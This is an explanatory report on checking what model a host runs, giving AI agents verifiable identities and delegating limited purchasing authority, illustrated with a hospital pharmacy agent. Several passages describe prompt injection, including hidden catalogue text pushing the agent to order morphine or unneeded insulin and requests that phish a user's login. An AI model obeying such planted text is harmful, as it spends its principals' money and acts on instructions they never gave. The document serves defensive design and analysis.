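| packs | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| boxes | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| crates | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Here the hospital expects "packs". If the host returned "boxes", the gap is 0.1, which rounding might explain. The gap for "crates" is 1.7, which is harder to attribute to rounding. The test averages the gaps over many tokens.

In matching tests, over 98% of the tokens were identical. The method distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with false alarms limited to 1%. Smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When honest hosts could use different GPUs, the standard version of the test missed some small changes in one of the three models, such as a slightly higher randomness setting.

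*DiFR* also describes a more sensitive version that compares compressed intermediate results. This version needed two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy of the model, but the host has to record these results.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a cheap check based on opening a few of the host's intermediate results. It relies on the assumption that different models produce clearly different results inside the network. The main options compare as follows:

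| Method | Model tested | Work for the host | Size of the evidence | Work for the checker | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Negligible if the cryptography holds |
| Song | Qwen3 0.6B | 450 s | 8 MiB | About 10 ms | About one in a million for skipping half the work; no protection below that |
| Opening a few intermediate results | Llama 2 7B | About 6 ms | 3.4 MB | 12 ms | Depends on the assumption about models |
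| TOPLOC | Llama 2 13B | 0.26 ms per token | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | 81 ms, with a copy of the model | None in its own tests |
| *DiFR*, comparing tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | None | The answer itself | One pass through a copy of the model | Almost none for 4-bit copies after 300 tokens |

The times come from different machines and models, so only the large gaps mean much.

Most of these methods need the host's help. Of the methods *From Models to Services* (2026) reviewed for checking what a provider ran, customers could use only the two-sample test on their own. *DiFR* adds another option for open-weight models. Customers who switch off the random choice of tokens have no noise to reproduce, so they can compare the provider's answers with those from their own copy of the model.

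The pharmacy could do this with real orders, choosing which ones to check after the host has answered, so the host couldn't use the genuine model just for test questions. A customer of a company that keeps its weights secret can't repeat the work and has to rely on attestation or zero-knowledge proofs. Jin and colleagues propose re-running the work of secret models inside protected hardware, and their proposal covers answers as well as training.

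### What the pharmacy learns

The hospital will probably do best with attestation when the server starts, followed by replays of randomly chosen orders. The replays provide a second check in case somebody has broken the chip's protection. Zero-knowledge proofs are still slow, and their main advantage is hiding the model's weights, which doesn't help here because anyone can download them.

If both checks succeed, the hospital has good evidence that the server loaded the approved program and the compressed weights the hospital signed, and that those weights produced the orders it replayed. The hospital can also have the program measure the agent's standing instructions to detect any later edit.

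Those instructions can be harmful even if their hash matches. If a colleague added a line favouring one supplier before the hospital approved them, the expected hash was computed with that line included. The measurement also doesn't cover text the agent reads while working, so the attestation will remain valid after a prompt injection, and a replay will confirm only that the genuine model wrote the order.

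## Giving each AI agent an identifier

The hospital can now check what its server runs, but the wholesaler sees only an incoming order. To refuse a copy of the agent that misbehaves and find out who is responsible for it, the wholesaler needs an identifier for the particular copy placing the order.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an ID. It defines an instance as a user together with a history of interaction, so one chat session is one instance. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a single Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history. A model card can't record what one user told an instance to do, or that an attacker hijacked it.

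An ID in this proposal has two parts. The identifier is a unique string, with one half for the AI system and the other for the instance, such as orders-4:a61f. The attributes are any information that could help someone decide how to deal with the instance, such as its deployer, test results, standing instructions or past incidents. Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers start with three attributes: a system card (like a model card, but for the whole system), a list of incidents involving the system, and links to related instances.

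Many instances don't run long enough to build up their own records. If the pharmacy's agent starts a new session every morning, the wholesaler has to judge it by the records of the system and the hospital. Chan and colleagues expect incident records for single instances to become more useful as agents run for longer.

### Three attacks on an ID

Before the wholesaler can rely on an ID, four things have to be true:

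1. The ID it received is the same as the one the author created.
2. The claimed author really created it.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that presents it.
4. The wholesaler has good reason to trust the author.

Chan and colleagues derive an attack from each of the first three conditions. The examples here are invented.

| Attack | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering: changing an ID on its way to the recipient | Someone deletes an incident from the ID that the hospital sent | An encrypted connection, as on secure websites |
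| ID spoofing: creating an ID and naming someone else as its author | A fraudster's ID claims to come from the hospital | The author's digital signature |
| Instance spoofing: using a genuine ID for another instance | A fraudster's agent presents an ID it received from the pharmacy's agent | A signature that ties the ID to particular outputs |

Instance spoofing is the hardest to stop, because the ID is genuine and the author's signature on it is valid. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from C2PA, a standard for signed statements about where images and other content came from. The pharmacy's agent could sign each order together with its ID and a fresh random number from the wholesaler. A thief who had copied the ID couldn't produce that signature without also copying the agent's private key.

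Chan and colleagues leave the fourth condition aside, and their defences don't make the attributes true.

### Copies, branches and combinations

Software can save, copy and combine sessions, so a deployer needs rules for when an instance counts as new. Chan and colleagues propose these, some of them tentatively:

| Event | Rule |
|---|---|
| A user starts a new session | New instance identifier |
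| A user reloads a saved session | Keep the old ID, or give a new one that links to it |
| A session splits into two branches, for example when a user asks for a second answer and continues from both | A separate ID for each branch, with links to the ancestor |
| Software combines several instances into one | New ID, which can link to the IDs of the parts |
| A user fine-tunes the system | New system identifier, with a link to the original's |
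| The deployer changes the underlying model | New system identifier |

The rules depend on what could have influenced the instance's behaviour. If somebody planted a hostile instruction in a session before it split, both branches contain it, and anyone dealing with either branch would want to see the original session's record. After the split, the branches no longer affect each other unless they interact or change something they share, such as a bank account.

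Links are also useful when one agent starts another. If the pharmacy's agent starts a helper to compare prices, the helper's ID would list the pharmacy's agent as its parent.

A user can easily break the link by pasting an old conversation into a new session, which the deployer will see as an unrelated instance. The user can also combine the answers of two instances in software on their own computer. Deployers could look for similar inputs from the same user, but Chan and colleagues consider such checks invasive and perhaps suitable only for high-stakes uses.

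### Tracing a scam call

Chan and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent starts several sub-agents, possibly at different deployers, and each one presents its ID to a telephone company before making calls. The company records the ID with each call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, follow the links to the original agent and find the user.

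An API key, the secret that a service gives to a customer's software, would be less useful for identifying an agent. It identifies a customer only to the service that issued it, so two telephone companies couldn't tell from their keys that the same agent made both sets of calls. Withdrawing a key also doesn't stop the agent from moving to another service.

IP addresses, which identify connections to the internet, are a stronger alternative. If the telephone company had recorded them, the police could ask internet providers who was using them. But a hosted agent's address might lead only to servers that many customers share. Chan and colleagues say that in this case IDs could save investigators time, but wouldn't necessarily enable an investigation that was otherwise impossible.

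Even the time saved depends on the scammer's cooperation. He could choose a deployer that doesn't issue IDs, or run the agents himself. A second deployer also wouldn't know about the parent agent unless somebody told it. Chan and colleagues reply that the telephone company could refuse service to agents without IDs. This would help against careless scammers, and it would force careful ones to get an ID under a false name or borrow one.

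### Certificates for running programs

*IDs for AI Systems* leaves open how to build such a scheme. The most mature building block is SPIFFE, a standard that gives running programs short-lived certificates. Each organisation can run its own issuer, usually with a program called SPIRE. Otsuka and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The organisation registers a name for the program, such as spiffe://hospital.example/pharmacy-orders, and the properties that the program must have.
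2. A small SPIRE component on each server examines any program that asks for a certificate. It can check the user account that the program runs under, the hash of its software package and details of the machine.
3. If the properties match, SPIRE issues a certificate with the registered name.
4. Two programs with certificates can then check each other when they open an encrypted connection.

Another program on the same server can't get the agent's certificate just by requesting it, because its properties won't match the agent's. This check is weaker on a rented server, where the host could falsify the properties. The payments company Block uses SPIFFE in production, along with related standards.

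The certificate also identifies only the two ends of one connection. If the pharmacy's order passes through a gateway, the wholesaler sees the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. A draft standard would solve this by having the agent sign a new token for each request. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the draft, its security considerations section still contained only a placeholder, "TODO Security".

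SPIFFE fits best inside one organisation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that agents often work across organisations that don't sufficiently trust each other's infrastructure. The wholesaler has no reason to accept a certificate from the hospital's issuer until the two agree to recognise each other's certificates.

### Names based on internet domains

The wholesaler probably already knows the hospital's web address. The Agent Name Service (ANS) would use this by linking an agent's identity to the domain name system (DNS), the directory that translates names such as hospital.example into network addresses. The first proposal, *ANS* (2025), described a directory of agents with names similar to domain names. *ANS v2* (2026) instead bases the agent's identity on an actual domain name, and a registration authority verifies that the applicant owns it. It also tracks changes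 to the agent's software.

The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced in June 2026 that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard. The standard would tie each identity to certificates and a public transparency log, according to It's FOSS's *AI Agents Could Get Verified Identities, Courtesy of DNS*. Biometric Update's *Linux Foundation unveils DNS-based identity standard for AI agents* reports that it would also accept Legal Entity Identifiers, which are standard codes for organisations. These codes could help the wholesaler work out whom to bill.

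Checking who owns a domain doesn't show that the owner is honest. As with PoisonGPT, a fraudster could register a name one letter away from the real one and get a valid identity for it.

Biometric Update also reports that ANS can detect whether an agent's code and history remain authentic and unchanged. A log can show when the registered version changed, but the wholesaler would still need something like hardware attestation to find out whether the server is running that version.

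### A registry based on security chips

Domain names can expire and pass to new owners, much like abandoned account names on Hugging Face. In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) therefore rejects them as permanent identities and proposes a registry in which identifiers never expire or pass to another agent. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It is not a standard, and the organisation has not endorsed it.

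Competing companies called registrars would enrol agents, and a single registry would store the records. The identifiers look like id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg. They contain no vowels or digits after the "id" prefix, so that nobody registers thousands of identities in the hope of getting a valuable word or number.

Drake defines five tiers according to how the agent protects its private key:

| Tier | Where the key is | Does every identity need its own device? |
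|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A security chip (TPM) in the machine | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or security token | Yes |
| Enclave | A protected area of a device's hardware | No |
| Virtual | A protected key from a cloud company | No |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

To enrol an agent in the sovereign tier, the registrar does the following:

1. It checks the chip maker's certificate for a key that belongs to that chip alone.
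2. It sends a random value in encrypted form, which only that chip can decrypt. The chip uses the value to prove that it created the agent's signing key itself.
3. It computes a hash of the chip's own public key and submits it to the registry.
4. The registry refuses the application if the chip already backs another identity.

An agent then gets access tokens from its registrar. Each token should last about five minutes. The agent has to prove that it holds its key whenever it uses a token, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

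The pharmacy would benefit less than a company with its own machines. A rented server often has only a virtual TPM, which would put the agent in the virtual tier. If the hospital rented a whole physical machine and enrolled its chip, the registry would reserve that chip for the hospital's agent forever, so later tenants couldn't use it for theirs.

The proposal is also at an early stage. Drake runs the existing registrar, the draft registry and both services he lists as accepting its credentials. So far, the registry can create and check identities but not carry out the other planned operations. Drake has tried the current method of proving a key's origin on only four chips.

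### What a copied agent can still do

| | Who issues the identity | What the issuer checks | What a copy can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Usually the organisation that runs the agent | Properties of the running program and its machine | Get a certificate with the same name if it runs on an approved server with the same properties |
| ANS | A registration authority | Ownership of a domain name | Pass as the original if it also has the private key |
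| Drake's registry | A registrar | Possession of the key and, in the top two tiers, the device | In the top two tiers, pass as the original only if it can use the original's device |

Copying an agent's weights and instructions is not enough to take over its identity in any of these schemes, so protecting its private key matters more. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) criticises the common practice of giving agents secrets they can export, and proposes keeping their keys in hardware, as passkeys do for people. Short-lived certificates also limit how long a stolen key is useful.

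A key stored in hardware can't be copied off the machine, but malware on the machine may be able to use it, and Drake acknowledges that such malware could act as the agent. Otsuka and colleagues expect that tying credentials to protected hardware would make cloning harder but not prevent it, since an operator can set up the same protected environment on several machines.

The hospital may also want copies of its own, for example to handle extra orders during a flu outbreak. With SPIFFE, ten copies could all have the name "pharmacy-orders". If the wholesaler wants to block one of them and keep serving the others, the hospital has to add an instance identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues propose.

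### Agents without a deployer

Chan and colleagues designed their ID scheme for deployers, but anyone can run an open-weight model on a home computer. If services required IDs, these users might have to go through a deployer or lose access to those services. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically issues certificates to websites. Software for running models could request an ID in the same way, though the paper leaves the details to future work.

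Decentralised identifiers are another option. In *AgentDID* (2026), whoever controls an agent creates its keys and registers an identifier for it, and separate issuers can then sign claims about the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) treats this kind of cryptographic identity as the main basis for trust in an agent, since nobody can forge its signatures without the private key. But a self-registered key proves only that the caller holds the same key as before. That may be enough for a discussion forum, but a wholesaler of prescription drugs needs to know who is legally responsible for the agent.

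Otsuka and colleagues object more generally that any rule strict enough to exclude untrustworthy agents will also exclude legitimate ones whose operators can't afford the necessary infrastructure, and that some of those operators will move to unmonitored channels. Chan and colleagues respond by focusing on services with large effects, such as big financial transactions, and letting agents without IDs use services at a limited rate. This seems a sensible compromise, although a low limit could still seriously disadvantage a small business.

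### Lent IDs and false attributes

An operator can lend its ID to someone else. For example, the hospital could let a clinic that the wholesaler has refused to supply use its agent's ID. Chan and colleagues expect owners to hesitate, because the borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a technical barrier as well: credentials should expire, the agent should be unable to transfer them, and cloud platforms should tie them to where the agent runs.

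These measures would stop the clinic from using the ID on its own computers, but the hospital's agent could still place an order and the hospital could pass on the goods. Chan and colleagues compare this to adults buying alcohol for minors and offer no remedy.

False attributes often result from neglect. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system card from the original release. A genuine ID that linked to this card would have given outdated information. They suggest regular audits, and the *Singapore Consensus* recommends that deployers renew an agent's attestation whenever the agent or its model changes. *AgentDID* has parties question an agent about its current state before dealing with it, but warns that the answers can't be assumed true without verification.

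### One operator with many identities

Creating many identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack. Someone with a thousand agents could flood a product with good reviews. They could also abandon an identity with a bad record and start again under a new one. Signatures can't prevent this, since each identity can have its own valid key.

Drake's top two tiers make the attack more expensive by requiring a separate device for each identity. If a security token cost $50, a thousand identities would cost $50,000. In the declared tier they would cost almost nothing, so a service that wants this protection has to accept only the top two tiers. It also has to trust the registrars. A dishonest registrar could invent device fingerprints and enrol a thousand software keys as if they were chips, and Drake concedes that the central registry couldn't detect this by itself. He proposes audits, accreditation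 and the removal of dishonest registrars.

Otsuka and colleagues mention limits on how fast agents can act, which also make Sybil attacks harder but don't prove that two agents have different operators. They list a lightweight defence against these attacks as an open research problem.

The wholesaler can avoid much of the problem by counting customers instead of agents. If it rations an antibiotic, it should set the limit per hospital, because under a limit per agent a hospital could get more of the drug by registering fifty agents.

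### The pharmacy agent's ID

For the agent that is running this morning, the hospital could issue the following ID, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry | How the wholesaler can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | pharmacy-orders-4:a61f | Compare it with earlier orders |
| Deployer | The hospital, at hospital.example | Check the certificate for the domain |
| Model | Hash of the compressed file | Ask for hardware attestation |
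| Instructions | Hash of the version approved on 2 November | Ask for attestation that covers the instructions |
| System card | Link to the hospital's description | Read it, and ask who audited it |
| Incidents | One duplicate order in October, by another instance | Compare with its own records |
| Parent | None | No independent check |
| Child | price-check-2:c09d | See whether the helper's ID names this agent as its parent |
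| Agent's key | Public key created at 7:00 | Check the agent's signature on the order |
| Valid until | 19:00 today | Compare with the time |
| Author | The hospital | Check the hospital's signature on the ID |

When the agent calls, the wholesaler sends it a fresh random number. The agent signs this number together with the order and the ID. If this signature and the hospital's signature on the ID are both valid, the wholesaler knows that the hospital issued the ID and that someone with this morning's key approved the order. A copy of the agent without the key fails the check. Anyone who steals the key can place orders until 19:00, unless the hospital withdraws the ID sooner.

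When a pharmacy's AI agent places an order with a wholesaler, the agent's ID doesn't show what it is allowed to buy. If the order includes opioids, the wholesaler needs separate evidence that the pharmacy gave the agent permission to order them.

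## Passing limited authority from a person to an agent

The quickest way to let the pharmacy's agent buy medicines is to give it a pharmacist's password for the wholesaler's website. The wholesaler then can't distinguish the agent from the pharmacist. If the agent orders opioids, the records will show that she ordered them, and she will find it hard to prove otherwise. She could also place an order herself and blame the agent. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that a shared account's log doesn't show whether an employee started an action, an agent acted for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task.

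The password also gives the agent all of the pharmacist's rights, including any right to order opioids, and she can withdraw them only by changing the password.

People share logins partly because many systems make proper sharing awkward. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, gives the example of Bob, who has permission to read Alice's file and wants Carol to read it too. Only Alice can change the list of permitted readers, so if she is away, Bob can either wait or give Carol his login. NIST reports that people now commonly give agents both their personal and their company logins. It also warns against running an agent under the user's own account on their computer, where every command the agent runs has the user's rights and appears in the logs as the user's.

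### Three tokens

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose replacing the borrowed login with credentials made for delegation. A service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action. The proposal extends OpenID Connect, the login standard that Sigstore also uses, and OAuth 2.0, the standard through which a user lets one online service use her account at another. It has three tokens, which are small pieces of signed data:

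- The user ID token identifies the person. It is the same token that websites already use for logins, and the login provider signs it.
- The agent ID token identifies the agent. It can also describe what the agent can and can't do.
- The delegation token contains the permission, its expiry time and hashes of the other two tokens. The person signs it.

The hashes prevent anyone from moving a permission to another agent. If the pharmacist authorises a stock-counting agent, and someone presents that agent's delegation token with the ordering agent's ID token, the hashes won't match.

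South and colleagues show why a service might benefit from information about an agent's limits. In their example, an agent that can read only text logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a user who can view everything in the patient's record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent ignores the video, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it hasn't used all the information. If the portal had received information about the limit, it could have asked a person to review the video.

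South and colleagues acknowledge that the design has drawbacks. Users might have to sign in separately at every service their agent visits, and the login provider could track those visits. Signed credentials that the agent presents directly would protect privacy better, but the software for renewing and withdrawing them is less mature. Most people also have no signing key, so the provider would probably have to keep one for them and could then sign delegations that the users never gave. The paper is a proposal and includes no test.

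### An OAuth exchange field by field

The hospital could already do much of this with OAuth and its published extensions. Suppose the pharmacy has an account with the wholesaler.

1. The agent asks the wholesaler's authorisation server, the program that issues permissions, for the right to order certain medicines.
2. The server sends the pharmacist to its own login page, so the agent never handles her password.
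3. She reads the request and approves it.
4. The server sends the agent a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for an access token.
5. The agent sends this token with every order, and the wholesaler's ordering system checks it.

The token might contain these fields, with invented entries and the short names that OAuth uses:

| Field | Entry | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (sub) | The head pharmacist, on the hospital's account | The wholesaler doesn't know whom to bill |
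| Actor (act) | pharmacy-orders-4:a61f | The order looks as if the pharmacist placed it herself |
| Audience (aud) | The wholesaler's ordering service | A dishonest service that receives the token could use it elsewhere |
| Scope | Listed medicines, no opioids; €3,000 an order, €5,000 a day | The agent can do whatever the pharmacist can |
| Expiry (exp) | 12:00 today | A stolen token keeps working until someone notices |
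| Key (cnf) | Hash of the agent's public key | Anyone who copies the token can use it |

The authorisation server signs the token, so the agent can't edit it. If the agent tries to order morphine, the ordering system will reject the request, even though the pharmacist could order it herself.

The actor field comes from an extension called Token Exchange. The extension distinguishes delegation, in which the agent acts for the pharmacist under its own name, from impersonation.

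In basic OAuth, the scope is usually a short label such as "orders", which can't express a sum of money. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows detailed terms, such as a product list and a maximum price.

The key field supports Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which the agent signs a short new statement for each request. The ordering system checks the signature against the key in the token. NIST recommends DPoP as a defence against token theft and notes that organisations often leave tokens unprotected in logs and configuration files.

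### Turning an instruction into a rule

A pharmacist would probably rather write "reorder whatever we're short of, but nothing dangerous" than fill in these fields, but no ordering system can enforce that instruction.

South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks and limiting the resources it can use, such as files, accounts or tools. Formal rules work well for resources because ordinary software can enforce a list of resources. Such rules describe open-ended tasks poorly, grow long, and often need rewriting for each system. Plain language is easier to write but leaves room for interpretation, and South and colleagues consider it too unreliable to be the only safeguard.

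One compromise is to let a language model draft formal rules from the user's plain instruction, then have the user correct and approve them. For a pharmacy, the draft might permit a list of medicines and exclude opioids. The pharmacist would still have to notice if the draft put no limits on insulin, which is dangerous in the wrong dose.

South and colleagues expect reviewers to miss some errors like this. They also warn that an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write overly permissive rules, and that rules become outdated as new resources appear. They leave for future work the question of how accurately models translate such instructions.

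Even with accurate translation, someone must still decide what to permit. Booth and colleagues asked how to give an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. If the pharmacist lists only last month's medicines, the agent can't respond to a new shortage, but any medicine she adds just in case also becomes available to an attacker.

### Permissions in a chain

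The pharmacy's agent may pass part of its authority to a helper. Let G₀ be the set of actions that the hospital permits the pharmacist, G₁ the set that she grants the agent, and G₂ the set that the agent grants the helper. She can't give away rights that she doesn't have, so the agent's effective permission is G₀ ∩ G₁, the actions that are in both sets. The helper can in turn receive only what the agent effectively has. For a chain of any length, the effective permission is

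Eₙ = G₀ ∩ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

An intersection can only stay the same or shrink, so no later grant can restore a right that an earlier one left out.

Every grant in the chain also has to be valid when the helper acts. If they expire at times t₀ to tₙ, the helper's permission therefore ends at the earliest of them:

tₙ* = min(t₀, t₁, …, tₙ)

The lowest limit on a single order applies for the same reason.

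| Grant | Products | Limit per order | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital to pharmacist | All medicines | €20,000 | 31 December |
| Pharmacist to agent | Antibiotics, insulin, non-opioid painkillers | €3,000 | 12:00 today |
| Agent to helper | Antibiotics, opioids | €4,000 | 15:00 today |
| What the helper may do | Antibiotics | €3,000 | 12:00 today |

The agent tried to give the helper opioids, a higher limit and three more hours, and none of these took effect.

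*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) states the same principle for agents that make payments, and stresses that the grants must never be combined. Suppose the agent also works for the hospital's stores department, which may add delivery addresses but can't buy medicines. With both sets of rights, the agent could send medicines to a new address, which neither the pharmacy nor the stores department can do alone. Each order should therefore use the rights of only one principal.

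The wholesaler could apply the rule itself by checking every grant in the chain, or it could trust an authorisation server to apply it by issuing each helper a token no broader than its parent's. NIST mentions the Transaction Tokens specification, which is intended to carry the original permission along a chain of people and agents and narrow it at each step.

When a chain of delegation crosses organisations, the two sides may also describe their resources differently. South and colleagues imagine a project agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes its limits in plain language. The accounting agent replies with a precise interpretation, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the project agent approves this interpretation before the work starts. The user still has to trust the other organisation to enforce the agreed limits.

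### Four helpers and one budget

Intersecting permissions does not enforce a limit on a total. The pharmacy's agent may spend €5,000 a day. Suppose it starts four helpers and allows each to spend €2,000 a day. Each grant looks acceptable on its own because it is below €5,000, but together the helpers can spend €8,000, which is €3,000 over the limit. In general, n helpers with a limit of c each can exceed a total limit L by up to nc − L when nc > L.

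The agent could instead give each helper €1,250. This is safe but wasteful, because a helper that needs €2,000 for one delivery of insulin can't place the order even if the others have spent nothing. With one shared counter, any helper can use whatever is left. The counter has to check the balance and deduct the amount in a single step. Otherwise two helpers could both see that €2,000 is left and both spend it.

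Blackburn and colleagues make this a central part of their protocol, which reserves the money before it authorises a payment. In their example, two requests for $4,000 arrive together when only $5,000 of the monthly budget remains. One gets the reservation and the other fails. For the pharmacy's helpers, the counter could work like this:

| Request | Amount | Available | Result | Left afterwards |
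|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper 1 | €2,000 | €5,000 | Reserved | €3,000 |
| Helper 2 | €2,000 | €3,000 | Reserved | €1,000 |
| Helper 3 | €2,000 | €1,000 | Refused | €1,000 |
| Helper 4 | €900 | €1,000 | Reserved | €100 |

If helper 1 cancels its order, the €2,000 becomes available again. But if the connection fails just after helper 2 sends its order, the hospital doesn't know whether the wholesaler received it. Resending the order could buy everything twice, and releasing the reserved money could allow overspending. The protocol therefore treats the outcome as unknown until the system has checked what happened.

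The protocol also ties each approval to one exact payment. The software computes a hash of the payer, payee, amount, destination account and other details, then issues a credential that works once and only for that hash. The payment system recomputes the hash just before it sends the money. If a fraudster has changed the supplier's bank account since the approval, the hashes differ and the system blocks the payment.

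*Provable Authority* reports no test or measurement of any of this. Executives of ChainIT, which sells the system, wrote the paper, so its claims need outside confirmation. The shared counter is the least doubtful part, since databases have long been able to check and change a number in one step. The rest depends on banks and payment companies checking the new credential, and Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that not all existing payment networks accept it.

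A counter also controls only the orders that pass through it. If the helpers can buy from two wholesalers and each wholesaler keeps its own €5,000 counter, the hospital could spend €10,000 a day. The hospital would do better to run one counter itself and send every order through it.

### The confused deputy

An agent with a valid permission can mistakenly use it for someone who lacks that permission. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy. The Decentralized Identity Foundation gives the example of a compiler, a program that reads a source file and writes its result to another file. The compiler runs with Bob's rights, and Bob may write to a log file that Alice may only read. If Alice names the log as the output file, the compiler uses Bob's permission to overwrite it for her.

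The traditional remedy is to make the compiler use Alice's permission for any file she names, so that her request fails. This is hard to do with an agent because a language model receives the pharmacist's instructions and a supplier's catalogue as one stream of text, and the surrounding software can't reliably determine which of them led to an order. If it could, it would give the catalogue no authority to order anything.

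Checks outside the model can still limit the damage. Suppose somebody hides instructions for the agent in a catalogue:

| What the hidden text asks for | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Morphine | The scope, which excludes opioids |
| €9,000 of antibiotics | The limit per order |
| Two orders of €2,900 on one day | The shared counter, which refuses the second |
| An order from another wholesaler | The audience field |
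| Delivery to a new address | A rule that allows only approved addresses |
| €2,900 of insulin that the pharmacy doesn't need | None of these checks |

The insulin order comes from the right agent, with the right key and within every limit. The token shows that the pharmacist permitted orders of this kind, but not that she wanted this one. The hospital might catch the order by checking it against stock records, though hidden text in those records could also mislead the agent.

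Ordinary program code has to make these checks. If the hospital asks the language model whether an order is within its limits, the hidden text may influence that answer too. South and colleagues similarly argue for formal rules, which still apply when someone has tricked the model. Under Blackburn and colleagues' protocol, the agent can propose a payment but has no unrestricted access to the bank account.

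Booth and colleagues also want to track where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that access rules can take their origin into account. For example, the hospital could require approval for any order the agent places after reading an outside web page. The insulin order would then need approval, but so would every legitimate order based on a supplier's current prices.

Prompt injection could also lead users to share passwords with agents again. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a feature for asking the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that this feature could be used to request a user's login, which would let the agent impersonate her. MCP's rules warn against using it to request sensitive information.

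National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes voluntary incident guidance from NIST and two other US agencies, published on 16 October 2026. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. Actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. A hospital that looked only for control incidents could therefore leave the insulin order out of its reports.

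### Asking a person each time

One way to establish intent is to ask the pharmacist before each order. A signature from her account may not be enough, because an agent with access to her credentials could produce it. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Dominic Forrest of iProov, a face verification company, raised this problem for passkeys, which replace passwords on many websites. iProov has released software that asks for proof of a live human face. This could show that a person approved the order, but the pharmacist may still approve a fraudulent one if the request looks convincing.

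An agent that asks for permission too often could train its user to click "allow" without reading, which South and colleagues call prompt fatigue. NIST compares the problem with an attack in which a criminal who has someone's password triggers login requests on the victim's phone until the victim accepts one to make them stop.

Suppose the pharmacy's agent asks for approval 50 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is hostile. The pharmacist will see a hostile request about once in 20 working days. Spending 30 seconds on each request will take her 25 minutes a day, and she is unlikely to still be reading carefully by the end of the month. However, NIST bases its argument on the comparison with login requests, and its post gives no figures for how often people approve agents' requests without reading them.

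Blackburn and colleagues' preferred remedy is to ask for approval less often. In their example, a finance director lets an agent pay approved cloud-service suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. A $50,000 payment to a new supplier needs her approval and a second person's. The two approvals cover only that payment and leave the agent's normal limits unchanged.

The pharmacy could ask for approval only when an order involves a new supplier, a new address or more than €3,000. An attacker who knew these rules would stay within them. The hospital should therefore set the daily limit at the amount it is willing to lose without anyone reviewing the orders, which here is €5,000.

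NIST mentions another approach, in which the user approves a "flight plan" for the whole task. Each morning, the agent could propose a list of, say, 14 medicines costing €3,400 in total. Once the pharmacist had approved the list, ordinary software would reject any order that wasn't on it, so hidden text that the agent read later in the day couldn't add anything. If the agent had read the text before it wrote the plan, the unneeded insulin might already be on the list, but the pharmacist would be more likely to notice it among 14 items than among 50 separate requests.

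Her approval is useful only if the order she sees is the one that goes out. Blackburn and colleagues attach her approval to the hash of the transaction, so any later change invalidates the approval. But she judges the order by what is on her screen, so the program that displays it has to be trustworthy. She also needs the authority to place the order herself. A technician who may not buy opioids can't make an opioid order valid by approving it.

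### Who is bound by the agent's order

Even if the agent exceeded its permission, the hospital might have to pay. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible when another party reasonably believed that the agent was authorised. South and colleagues note that courts developed such rules for human agents and that it is uncertain how they will apply to AI. They cite a ruling that held Air Canada responsible for information from its chatbot, although the airline had denied responsibility.

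A verifiable delegation could change what a supplier can reasonably believe about an agent's authority. If a delegation token excluded opioids and a wholesaler filled the agent's opioid order anyway, the wholesaler would probably struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent had permission.

South and colleagues also point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under the Act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one skips it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught. A hospital in one of these states could strengthen its position by writing the token check into its contract with the wholesaler.

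### NIST's questions and its ten tenets

NIST is trying to work out how organisations should put all this together. Its concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. Their questions included how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how it could convey what it intends to do, and what would limit the harm after a successful prompt injection. They proposed trying out standards including OAuth for permissions and SPIFFE for identifying running programs.

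Most of the 600-odd responses came with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update. Respondents disagreed, as NIST and Otsuka and colleagues do, about whether agents need new standards, but more of them wanted to build on the existing ones. This majority is fairly weak evidence, because anyone could respond, and companies that sell products based on current standards had an obvious reason to.

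NIST has since widened the project to cover consumer uses as well as agents inside enterprises. Consumer uses will be harder because a company has little control over its customers' agents and, as NIST admits, may be unable to tell an agent from the customer if the two share a login.

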